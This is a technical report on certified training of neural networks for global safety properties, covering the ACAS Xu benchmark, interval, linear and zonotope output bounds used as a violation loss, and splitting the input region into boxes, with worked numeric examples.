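# Training neural networks to satisfy global properties by bounding outputs and splitting the input domain

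## What a global property is and why examples cannot prove it

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. Training sets those weights by comparing the network's outputs with the desired outputs on a finite set of examples. The trained network usually works well on other inputs, but a small change to an input it handles correctly can produce a badly wrong output. For a network that issues steering instructions to an aircraft, engineers want a proof that a given kind of mistake cannot happen, not just a good test score.

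Formal verification of neural networks looks for such proofs. Most of its methods take a trained network and try to prove that it meets a requirement. Certified training makes the proof part of training. In the version for whole regions of inputs, the training program computes a set that contains every output the network can produce on a region, penalises the part of the set that breaks the requirement, and splits the region wherever the set is too loose.

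### Networks and properties

Most of this work concerns feed-forward networks with ReLU units. Such a network maps a vector of numbers x to a vector of numbers y through a fixed sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. Between layers, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces every negative number by zero. Written out,

f(x) = W_L · relu( … relu(W_1·x + b_1) … ) + b_L, with relu(z) = max(z, 0).

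As long as no ReLU switches between zero and non-zero output, the network's output is a linear function of its input, so f consists of linear pieces joined at their edges.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *ART*, give an example small enough to work through by hand. A car's radar measures an object's approach speed v and its direction θ. The network computes q₁ = relu(v + 0.5θ) and q₂ = relu(v − θ), then a score y₁ = q₁ − q₂ for reporting the object and a score y₂ = 0.5q₁ + q₂ for ignoring it. The higher score wins. The requirement is that the car should never ignore an object in front of it that is stationary or coming closer:

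for all v in [0, 5] and θ in [0.5, 2.5]: y₁ > y₂.

Every property in this report consists of a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input, and a condition on the outputs. Lin and colleagues allow the condition to be any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". The network satisfies the property if every input in the box leads to an output that meets the condition.

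The toy network gives the correct result at v = 1, θ = 1, where the scores are 1.5 and 0.75, but fails at v = 4, θ = 1, where they are 1.5 and 5.25 and the car ignores an approaching object. Some algebra finds all the failures. Inside the box, the network is correct (y₁ > y₂) exactly where v < 1.5θ, which is 45% of the area. The algebra is easy because only one ReLU switches inside the box, whereas hundreds can switch in a realistic network.

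Much of the verification literature deals with local robustness, a narrower requirement. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines it around a data point with a known correct label, requiring every input within a distance ε of that point to receive the same label. Even a thousand such proofs cover only small neighbourhoods and leave the inputs between them unverified. Someone who knows the application specifies a global property by writing down a region of inputs and what must hold there, without starting from a data point.

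A global property holds for every input in a stated region, however far from the training data. That region may be the whole input range or a thin slice of it. The word "global" has a stronger meaning in "global robustness", which concerns the stability of the outputs over the entire input space. Global robustness compares pairs of inputs, so it does not fit the form above.

### The ACAS Xu networks

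The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal turn advisories. Its developers first stored the logic in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether it would fit on certified avionics hardware. Neural networks that approximate the table need less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) defined ten properties for a prototype set of these networks that researchers still use as a benchmark.

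Seven variables describe an encounter. The developers fixed two of them in advance, the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds), and trained one network for each combination, hence 45 networks. The other five variables are the inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the angle to the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading, in radians
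- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds, in feet per second

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs and produces five scores, one per advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The lowest score determines the advisory, not the highest as in the radar example.

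Property 3 says that if the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not output "clear of conflict". As inequalities:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ 3.1416, 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200, 960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200

must imply that at least one of the four turn advisories has a lower score than "clear of conflict". The output condition is thus four linear inequalities joined by "or". At these speeds the aircraft cover the distance between them in under a second. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The three exceptions are those where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last for at least another minute.

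The other properties differ in their input regions and output constraints. Property 1 needs a single inequality: for a distant and much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1500. Property 6 excludes a band of angles in the middle of its region, so the region has to be described with two boxes. Property 7 forbids strong turns across the full input range of one network, because the vertical separation there is large.

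### What a finite set of tests leaves open

Earlier certification of collision avoidance logic included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that even this many simulations cannot rule out faulty behaviour in a continuous network.

Examples cannot prove a global property partly because they may miss the inputs it covers. The box of property 3 takes up about one forty-millionth of the full input range, so 1.5 million inputs drawn evenly from that range would most likely include none from the box. Testers can fix this with more effort, since each simulated flight passes through many states and they can also draw points from inside the box on purpose.

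No amount of effort mends the rest. Three ReLUs are enough to build a spike. The function

relu(x − a) − 2·relu(x − a − d) + relu(x − a − 2d)

is zero everywhere except between a and a + 2d, where it climbs to height d and comes down again. A large enough weight makes the spike as tall as one likes. Now take any finite set of test inputs. Along any one input dimension there is a gap between neighbouring test values, and a narrow enough spike fits into it. So for every network that passes the tests, there is a slightly larger network that gives identical outputs on all of them and breaks the property in between.

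Samples would be enough if one knew a limit on how fast the outputs can change as the input changes (a Lipschitz constant), and Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe search methods that use such a limit. But the limit is itself a claim about every input in the region, so someone has to prove it first.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one entrant that relies on sampling, SobolBox. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the best samples, and declares a property true if those extremes satisfy it. Its developer calls these verdicts high-confidence but unsound. On ACAS Xu, SobolBox answered 157 of 186 queries and received no penalties. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, where the leading tools found 12 violated properties, it found 10 and received penalties for two answers.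 Sampling of this kind is often right, but its output doesn't show which answers are wrong.

A single counterexample, an input that violates the property, is enough to disprove it. But it does not show how many other violations there are, so training the network to behave correctly on that input may not fix the region around it. Lin and colleagues tried training on individual inputs with eight ACAS Xu networks, once using 5,000 points sampled from the property regions and once using counterexamples found by a verifier. Both attempts failed to enforce the properties in most cases.

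### What a verifier adds

A verifier checks the whole box at once by searching for an input in it whose output breaks the condition. If the verifier can show that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

Reluplex, the program of Katz and colleagues, does this exactly. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed as zero or non-zero, the network is linear and the search becomes a linear program, which the standard simplex method solves quickly. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2^300 combinations of states, too many to try one by one. Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input, repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits into two cases only at a ReLU where repair keeps failing. It handled networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but it was slow. Proving property 1 for 41 networks took about 110 hours in total, and the runs for the other four networks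 and for property 7 timed out. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

A verification method is sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it can prove every true one given enough time. The Reluplex procedure is both in theory, but the program computes with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues concede that their checks on rounding error do not restore a strict guarantee of soundness.

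Many faster methods give up completeness. They compute an output bound, a set that contains every output the network can produce on the box and usually some that it cannot. If the whole set meets the condition, the property holds. If part of the set violates the condition, the result is inconclusive, because the network may not be able to produce the violating outputs. Inconclusive results are common. The competition included a deliberately simple baseline, SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples and then computes bounds on the undivided box. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu queries that are true. The stronger tools prove most or all of the rest by branch-and-bound, which bounds the region, splits the problem where the bound is inconclusive, and repeats on the parts.

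With these tools, checking finished networks of this size has become routine. In the 2026 competition, each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools settled all of them, finding that 139 properties hold and 47 are violated. A verifier only checks the property as written, so a violation is not always dangerous. At least 35 of the 47 violations concern property 2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Katz and colleagues report that these violations were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

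### Proof after training and proof during training

When a verifier finds a violation, it gives the engineer a counterexample but doesn't show how to change the weights. Engineers can instead include the verifier's computation in the training loss, the number that training tries to make small. At each step, the program computes a bound on the network's outputs over the box. The violation loss is the distance from the worst output within that bound to the outputs the property permits. Its gradient shows which way to adjust the weights. Lin and colleagues prove that when the violation loss reaches zero, the network satisfies the property, so no separate verification is needed.

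The bound must be quick to compute, because training recomputes it at every step, and it must be differentiable almost everywhere. An exhaustive search like that of Reluplex is a poor fit, so certified training uses sound but incomplete bounds, which are loose. On a large box, the violation loss can stay positive for a network that has no violation, and the gradient then changes the weights to correct errors that do not exist. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, which is the reason for splitting the region.

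The idea of starting coarse and adding detail only where a proof fails comes from software verification, where it is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (2010) credits the framework to Kurshan. A program has far too many states to examine one by one, so the verifier groups them into a few abstract states, making sure that every real run of the program has a counterpart in the abstract system. If no abstract run reaches an error, the program is correct. If one does, the verifier checks whether the real program can follow the same path. If it can, the verifier has found a bug. Otherwise, the counterexample is spurious, a product of the coarse grouping, and the verifier splits abstract states to remove that path and tries again. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) illustrates such a split with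 a single state cut in two. The loop ends when the verifier finds a proof or a real bug, or runs out of time.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, applied the scheme to neural networks almost unchanged. They merge neurons to get a smaller network whose output is never below the original's, verify the smaller network, and split merged neurons again when a counterexample turns out to be spurious. Lin and colleagues, whose "abstraction refinement-guided training" takes its name from the same tradition, keep the network whole and split the box of inputs. They choose which boxes to split by the size of the violation loss rather than by spurious counterexamples. Their loop also changes the weights in every round, whereas in software verification the program stays fixed while the abstraction becomes more precise.

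## Output bounds as a training loss

The violation loss depends on the output bound Y. Computing the exact set of outputs is as hard as verification, so training programs use a larger set with a simple shape, usually intervals, linear bounds or zonotopes. These differ mainly in how they treat a ReLU whose input z can be either negative or positive. Suppose l ≤ z ≤ u on the box. The ReLU is stable if u ≤ 0, where it always outputs zero, or if l ≥ 0, where it outputs z unchanged. If l < 0 < u, it is unstable, and the bound has to cover both negative and positive inputs.

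The radar network from the previous section has one unstable ReLU on its box (v from 0 to 5, θ from 0.5 to 2.5). The property requires y₁ > y₂, so the worst output is the one with the largest y₂ − y₁. In terms of the hidden units, y₂ − y₁ = −0.5q₁ + 2q₂. The sum v + 0.5θ is at least 0.25 on the box, so the first ReLU is stable and

y₂ − y₁ = −0.5v − 0.25θ + 2·relu(v − θ).

This is negative where v ≤ θ. Where v > θ, it equals 1.5v − 2.25θ, which has a maximum of 7.5 − 1.125 = 6.375 at v = 5, θ = 0.5. Any bound above 6.375 has a gap, the difference between the worst output the bound allows and the worst output the network produces.

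### Intervals

Interval bounds give each neuron a lower and an upper limit and nothing else. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each range by its centre and its radius (half its width). A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

new centre = W · centre + b, new radius = |W| · radius,

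where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The ReLU rule is even simpler. Since a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, it maps the range [l, u] to [relu(l), relu(u)]. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

In the radar example the box has centre (2.5, 1.5) and radius (2.5, 1). For v + 0.5θ the rule gives centre 3.25 and radius 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, and for v − θ it gives centre 1 and radius 2.5 + 1 = 3.5. Continuing through the network:

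v + 0.5θ in [0.25, 6.25], v − θ in [−2.5, 4.5]

q₁ in [0.25, 6.25], q₂ in [0, 4.5]

y₁ = q₁ − q₂ in [−4.25, 6.25], y₂ = 0.5q₁ + q₂ in [0.125, 7.625]

The largest difference that these ranges allow is 7.625 − (−4.25) = 11.875, so the gap is 5.5.

The gap arises because the intervals don't record which values occur together. A value of 11.875 would require q₁ to be 6.25 in the formula for y₂ and 0.25 in the formula for y₁ at the same time. Gowal and colleagues avoid this contradiction by merging the last linear layer with the property. Bounding −0.5q₁ + 2q₂ directly gives −0.5 · 0.25 + 2 · 4.5 = 8.875, which reduces the gap from 5.5 to 2.5. The remaining 2.5 comes from the previous layer, where q₁ = 0.25 requires v = 0, while q₂ = 4.5 requires v = 5. Both units depend on the same v, but the intervals after the first layer don't record this.

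### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep that dependence by expressing everything in terms of the inputs. For an unstable ReLU, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, use one line above it and one below:

s · z ≤ relu(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l), with any slope s between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at z = l and z = u. For a stable ReLU, both lines coincide with the function, so the bound is exact. The method, called CROWN, starts at the output and works backwards. To get an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its lower line, until only a linear function of the inputs is left. This function reaches its maximum over a box when each input with a positive coefficient is at its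 upper limit and the others are at their lower limits.

In the radar example, l = −2.5 and u = 4.5, so the upper line is relu(v − θ) ≤ (4.5/7)(v − θ + 2.5). Substituting it gives

y₂ − y₁ ≤ −0.5v − 0.25θ + (9/7)(v − θ + 2.5) = (22v − 43θ + 90)/28.

The coefficient of v is positive and that of θ is negative, so the bound is largest at v = 5, θ = 0.5, where it equals 178.5/28 = 6.375. This is also the true maximum, because at this corner v − θ reaches its upper limit of 4.5, where the line touches the ReLU. The bound is rarely exact for a larger network, since one input would have to put every unstable ReLU at the right end of its range.

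Zhang and colleagues choose the lower line's slope, s, to minimise the area between the line and the ReLU, which gives s = 1 if u ≥ |l| and s = 0 otherwise. This rule, together with allowing the two lines different slopes, let them certify robustness on large networks up to 26% further from a data point than Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope. However, minimising the area does not always give the best bound on the output. For the lower bound on y₂ − y₁, which the radar property doesn't need, the rule picks s = 1 and gives −5.625. Setting s = 0 would give −3.125, and s = 0.25 would give −1.875, the true minimum.

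CROWN needs l and u for every neuron in a layer before it can draw that layer's lines, so it repeats the backward substitution for each layer in turn. For m layers of n neurons, the running time grows as m²n³. This is far slower than computing intervals, but it still takes only about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in 2019, uses essentially the same pair of lines, and Lin and colleagues used DeepPoly in their ART experiments.

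CROWN also works for functions other than ReLU networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension that bounds any function built from supported elementary operations, including a controller combined with a model of the machine it controls.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a set of the form

{ c + Gβ : every entry of β between −1 and 1 },

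with a centre c and a matrix G whose columns are called generators. Each entry of β is a dial that all neurons share. The radar box, for instance, is v = 2.5 + 2.5β₁, θ = 1.5 + β₂. A linear layer maps the zonotope exactly, to centre Wc + b and generators WG. The two sums in the first layer become 3.25 + 2.5β₁ + 0.5β₂ and 1 + 2.5β₁ − β₂, and both still contain the dial for v.

At a ReLU, the output set is no longer a zonotope and the method has to enclose it. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, replace an unstable ReLU by the line m · z with m = u/(u − l) and compute how far the ReLU can lie from this line. The error is smallest at z = 0, where it is zero, and largest at the two ends, where it is m · |l|. The program adds half of this range to the centre and gives the other half a new dial. In the example, m = 4.5/7 ≈ 0.643 and the error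 lies between 0 and 1.607, so

q₂ = 0.643 · (1 + 2.5β₁ − β₂) + 0.804 + 0.804β₃.

The ReLU's graph now lies in a parallelogram whose upper edge is CROWN's upper line, so the highest y₂ − y₁ is again 6.375. The lower edge has the same slope, as in Fast-Lin. Unlike CROWN, the zonotope method needs only a single forward pass, but each unstable neuron adds a column to G that every later layer must process.

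The table compares the bounds on the radar network. The property depends only on the right-hand column.

| Bound | Lowest y₂ − y₁ | Highest y₂ − y₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Real range of the network | −1.875 | 6.375 |
| Intervals, each output bounded separately | −6.125 | 11.875 |
| Intervals, last layer merged with the property | −3.125 | 8.875 |
| Linear bounds, slope chosen by area | −5.625 | 6.375 |
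| Zonotope | −3.839 | 6.375 |

On the left, the linear bound is looser than the merged intervals. Linear bounds are usually tighter, but this isn't guaranteed for every network and output.

### From a bound to a loss

The loss starts from the distance between a single output y and the outputs that the property permits. Lin and colleagues build this distance up from the parts of the property. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the rules are:

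- for one inequality a·y ≤ b, the distance is max(a·y − b, 0) / ‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a
- for "A and B", it is the larger of the distances to A and to B
- for "A or B", it is the smaller of the two

Negating an inequality reverses it. The rule for "and" can underestimate the true distance. If the property requires y₁ ≤ 0 and y₂ ≤ 0, the output (3, 4) gets the value 4, although the nearest permitted point, (0, 0), is 5 away. The proof still holds because it relies only on the value being zero for permitted outputs and positive for all others.

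The violation loss is the largest such distance over the bounded output set:

L = max over y in Y of dist(y, property).

For the radar network, the distance is max(y₂ − y₁, 0)/√2. Separate intervals give a loss of 11.875/√2 ≈ 8.40, and linear bounds give 6.375/√2 ≈ 4.51.

Properties with "or" are harder to evaluate, because the program has to maximise a minimum. A shortcut is to find the worst distance for each alternative separately and take the smallest. The result is never below the true L, so a zero is still a proof, but getting a zero is a stricter condition than the property itself. ACAS Xu property 3 is satisfied if, at each input, some turn advisory has a lower score than "clear of conflict". With the shortcut, the same turn advisory must have a lower score than "clear of conflict" on the entire box.

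The proof that zero loss implies the property takes three steps.

1. Take any input x in the box. At every layer the bound contains all values that the network can produce from the previous layer's set, so the final output f(x) lies in Y.
2. L is the largest distance in Y, so dist(f(x), property) ≤ L = 0.
3. A distance is never negative, so dist(f(x), property) = 0, and f(x) satisfies the property.

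Since x was arbitrary, the property holds on the whole box. The last step assumes that the inequalities are non-strict (≤ or ≥). With a strict inequality such as y₁ > y₂, a tie also has distance zero, so zero loss only proves y₁ ≥ y₂. If the property instead requires y₁ ≥ y₂ + 0.001, zero loss proves y₁ > y₂.

The converse fails, because a network can satisfy the property and still have a positive loss. If we add 7 to y₁ in the radar network, the largest real value of y₂ − y₁ falls to 6.375 − 7 = −0.625, so the network never ignores an object in the box. Separate intervals still give an upper bound of 11.875 − 7 = 4.875, for a loss of about 3.45. Merged intervals give 1.875, which also fails to prove the property, while linear bounds give −0.625 and prove it. For a single inequality, the bound succeeds exactly when its gap is no larger than the margin, the distance by which the network's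 worst real output lies on the safe side. Measured in y₂ − y₁, the margin here is 0.625, and the gaps are 5.5 for separate intervals, 2.5 for merged intervals and 0 for linear bounds.

### Gradients through a bound

Training adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes with that weight. The bounds are computed with multiplications, additions, absolute values, maxima and minima, plus the division in u/(u − l). All of these have derivatives except at isolated kinks, where the software uses one of the neighbouring slopes. Standard training libraries can therefore apply the chain rule backwards from the loss, through the bounds on each layer, to every weight.

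The gradient describes the bound, however, and the bound can change differently from the network. Call the weight of v in the first hidden unit w, so that q₁ = relu(w·v + 0.5θ), with w = 1 at the start. Near w = 1, the highest y₂ − y₁ is

- −2.5w + 8.875 for the real network
- −2.5w + 8.875 according to linear bounds
- 8.875 according to merged intervals
- 2.5w + 9.375 according to separate intervals

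Raising w makes the real network safer, because it raises the score for reporting the object at the worst corner. Linear bounds give the correct gradient for w. Merged intervals give no gradient, and separate intervals give one with the opposite sign, so a gradient step on their loss would lower w and make the worst real violation larger. A loose bound can therefore move some weights in the wrong direction, but not necessarily all of them. For the weight of v in the second unit, the gradients from all the bounds agree with the network's.

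However, training on a loose bound also tightens the bound by changing the network. Gowal and colleagues found that interval bounds, which are loose for an ordinary network, became much tighter during training because the weights adapted to them. A later section discusses why training on looser bounds can even work better than training on tight ones.

### How these losses developed

Computing with sets of values comes from program analysis, where it is called abstract interpretation and goes back to Cousot and Cousot (1977). Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018), in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, turned it into a training method, DiffAI. They propagated sets such as zonotopes through the network and trained on the worst case the sets allowed. According to *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), other early methods with provable guarantees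 worked only on small networks with at most two convolutional layers. That paper extended DiffAI to standard image networks such as ResNet-34 and added a small language for writing training objectives, in which users can state properties other than robustness.

Gowal and colleagues instead used plain intervals and showed how effective they could be. They trained image classifiers for local robustness, allowing every pixel in a training image to change by up to ε, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. From the resulting output bounds they formed a worst-case set of scores, with the correct class at its lower bound and all other classes at their upper bounds. They applied the usual classification loss to these scores and mixed it with the ordinary loss on the unchanged image. Unlike the distance loss above, a classification loss never reaches zero, so one has to compare the bounds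 themselves to check whether the property holds.

Training on the full box from the start was unstable, so Gowal and colleagues began with ε = 0 and raised it slowly while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. On handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with ε = 0.3, the share of test images not proven to be classified correctly fell from 19.32%, the best earlier result, to 8.05%. On small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) with ε = 8/255, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96%.

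DiffAI and interval training use a set only to find its worst point, and the gradient comes from that point alone. Koller and colleagues train on the whole zonotope. Their loss for an image with box radius ε is

(1 − τ) · (ordinary loss at the centre) + (τ/ε) · (size of the output zonotope),

where τ sets the balance and the size is the root of the summed squares of all entries of G, divided by the number of outputs. The gradient assigns every point of the set its own direction, and the size term pulls them all towards the centre. This loss contains no property. It makes the output set small, in the hope that a small set around a correct output will not touch a wrong one, and a separate check has to confirm that afterwards.

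For that check Koller and colleagues allowed only a single zonotope pass, with no branch-and-bound. Averaged over the best three of five runs, their method proved 95.9% of MNIST test images robust at ε = 0.1, against 95.6% for interval training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 it proved 37.8%, between interval training (36.8%) and a newer method, SABR (40.0%). But it classified 63.9% of the unchanged CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 46.5% for interval training and 54.2% for SABR. On the harder TinyImageNet dataset it proved only 0.02%, though SABR's figure was also low, at 3.7%. An attack is a search within the box for an input that the network gets wrong. For networks trained on attacks instead of bounds, the check proved no images robust on any dataset. Such a network may resist attacks well even though its bounds are far too loose for a quick proof.

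*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses zonotopes to train a neural network as a barrier certificate and to verify it during training. A barrier certificate is a function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

In image classification, the best current methods combine bounds with attacks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare their own method of this kind, AD-CERT, with several others and with plain interval training. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness:

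| Dataset and ε | Interval training | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.80% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82% | 28.19% |

Two of these rows, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet, use the same datasets and radii as Koller and colleagues. The figures here are higher than theirs, partly because the verifier uses branch-and-bound. Progress since 2018 has been mostly at small radii. At 8/255, plain interval training is within a percentage point of the best ReLU network, and the only clearly better result (40.39%) comes from SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change.

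The newer methods gained accuracy by using a training loss that is no longer an upper bound on the worst case, so the proof has to come from a complete verifier after training. AD-CERT adds a small multiple of the interval loss to a term that trains the network on attacked images to imitate a second, attack-resistant network. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 for the interval part. Certified accuracy at first rose as they reduced the weight, then collapsed. SABR computes intervals only on a smaller box around an input found by an attack, so its loss does not cover the rest of the neighbourhood. This approach is reasonable for certifying as many separate images as possible. But a global property has to hold without exception, so a loss that guarantees the property when it reaches zero is much more useful.

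### Why small-neighbourhood methods fail on whole regions

Lin and colleagues point out that the error of the bounds is tolerable in small neighbourhoods but becomes significant for global properties. At v = 1, θ = 2, the radar network correctly reports the object, with y₂ − y₁ = −1. If both inputs vary by 0.01, the worst real value is −0.9925, and separate intervals give −0.9775. The gap of 0.015 is much smaller than the margin of 0.9925, so even the crudest bound proves the property. On the full box, the same method has a gap of 5.5 for the same network.

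Widening a box enlarges the gap and can shrink the margin. As long as every ReLU stays stable, the interval gap grows in proportion to the box's width. For an image network certified at ε = 2/255, the box covers under 2% of each pixel's range, and widening it to the full range would multiply the radius of every first-layer sum by about 64. Linear bounds and zonotopes are exact while all ReLUs are stable, but a wide box makes many of them unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds an error that later layers can magnify. The margin cannot grow, because the wider box contains every input in the smaller one and possibly worse ones.

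Local robustness is also easier to satisfy, because a network can tighten its bounds by keeping its outputs nearly constant in each small neighbourhood, with little loss in task performance. Over a whole operating region, the network has to react to its inputs. A collision avoidance network that gave nearly the same scores for every intruder position would have very tight bounds but be useless. The size penalty of Koller and colleagues would push training towards such a network. A violation loss with a large gap does so less directly, because flattening the outputs is one way to lower the bound.

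Some global properties don't require splitting. If the region is thin or the network has a large margin, a bound on the undivided box can be enough, as it was for some of the ACAS Xu queries. For other properties, the program can cover the same region with smaller boxes. Halving the radar box along each dimension lowers the worst interval bound from 11.875 to 9.125 before any training.

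## Splitting the input region

Proofs for the pieces always combine into a proof for the whole region, so splitting helps only if it tightens the bounds on the pieces. It usually does, but by how much depends on which box the program splits and along which input.

### Partitions and refinements

A partition of a box B is a finite set of boxes B₁, …, Bₙ that together cover B. A refinement replaces one of these boxes with smaller boxes that cover it. The result is again a partition of B, so a program can refine any number of times, splitting one part of the region into small boxes while leaving large boxes elsewhere.

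Lin and colleagues prove that a network satisfies a property on B if it satisfies the property on every box of a partition:

1. Take any input x in B. The boxes cover B, so x lies in at least one of them, say Bᵢ.
2. The property holds on Bᵢ, so f(x) meets the output condition.
3. Since x was arbitrary, the property holds on all of B.

The boxes may share edges or overlap, but a hole between two of them would invalidate step 1. Both halves of a split therefore have to use exactly the same number for the cut. The loss of a partition is the sum of the violation losses of its boxes. Violation losses are never negative, so the sum is zero only if every box has zero loss.

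Splitting has a second benefit for properties that contain an "or". With the shortcut from the previous section, the same turn advisory has to satisfy ACAS Xu property 3 on the whole box. After a split, weak left can satisfy it on one piece and weak right on another.

### The radar box in four pieces

Cutting v at 2.5 and θ at 1.5 divides the radar box into four. On the piece with v from 0 to 2.5 and θ from 0.5 to 1.5, the interval rules give q₁ in [0.25, 3.25] and q₂ in [0, 2]. Hence y₁ is at least 0.25 − 2 = −1.75, y₂ is at most 1.625 + 2 = 3.625, and y₂ − y₁ is at most 5.375. The other pieces work the same way:

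| v | θ | Interval bound on y₂ − y₁ | Real maximum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.375 | 2.625 | 2.75 |
| 0 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 3.125 | 0.375 | 2.75 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 9.125 | 6.375 | 2.75 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 6.875 | 4.125 | 2.75 |
| Whole box | | 11.875 | 6.375 | 5.5 |

For this network, the gap equals the width of the box in v plus a quarter of its width in θ, as long as the worst real output lies at the corner with the highest v and the lowest θ. The gap is therefore 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 on the whole box and 2.5 + 0.25 = 2.75 on every piece, since the pieces all have the same widths. A later section covers how fast gaps close in general.

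All four true maxima are positive, so the network breaks the property on every piece. The repaired network from the previous section, with 7 added to y₁, satisfies the property, but separate intervals still give an upper bound of 4.875 on the whole box. On the four pieces, the upper bounds are −1.625, −3.875, 2.125 and −0.125. The negative bounds prove the property on three pieces, so only the piece with fast objects at small angles remains unproven.

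### Choosing a box and a dimension

A verifier has to handle every unproved box, so the order in which it splits them mainly affects how soon it finds a counterexample. The order matters more during training, because the next change to the weights may make a box provable without a split. In each round, Lin and colleagues split a fixed number of boxes, chosen for having the largest violation loss. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) train controllers for machines such as drones with a method called CT-BaB. It splits every unproved box after each pass through the training set. Later weight changes can break the property on a box that was already proved, so CT-BaB keeps all boxes in the loss and splits such a box again if necessary.

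The choice of which input dimension to split can decide whether a proof succeeds. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, use a toy steering network that computes (2x + 3y) − (x + y) from a distance x between 4 and 6 and an angle y between 1 and 5. The output must not exceed 20. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 22 over the whole input region, although the real maximum is 16. Splitting the angle's range in half lowers the bound to 20, which proves the property, while splitting the distance's range in half lowers it only to 21.

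The simplest rule halves the longest edge, which takes almost no computation. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) includes it as a basic method. But which edge is longest depends on the units. If the radar reported θ in degrees, with the weights adjusted to match, the box would be about 115 wide in θ and still 5 wide in v. For the repaired network, the rule would then cut θ five times in a row and produce 32 thin slices, and interval bounds could not prove the property on any of them.

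Multiplying each width by a gradient removes this problem, because a change of units scales the two factors in opposite directions. ReluVal, a verifier by Wang and colleagues, uses the network's gradients to estimate which input most influences the output, then halves that input's range. Lin and colleagues use a similar score during training. They multiply the derivative of the violation loss with respect to each input by the width of the box in that input. The verifier α,β-CROWN can use the coefficients of its linear bound in place of gradients. For the radar network, the upper bound (22v − 43θ + 90)/28 gives v a score of 22/28 · 5 ≈ 3.9 and θ a score of 43/28 · 2 ≈ 3.1, so α,β-CROWN would split v.

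These scores measure how much an input moves the output or its bound, not how much it contributes to the gap. An input that affects the output only linearly can have a high score even though linear bounds already treat it exactly. Li and colleagues often prefer the coefficient rule to splitting the longest edge, but concede that it does not always help.

To choose a split, CT-BaB halves the box along each input dimension in turn, computes the loss of both halves, and keeps the split with the lowest total. With separate intervals on the repaired radar network, this rule cuts v four times and then θ once, each time splitting the only box that is still unproved, and finishes with six boxes. A uniform grid of boxes the size of the smallest one would need 32, most of them in places where a large box was enough. Shi and colleagues reject a uniform split of the whole region because it can't concentrate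 on the hardest parts.

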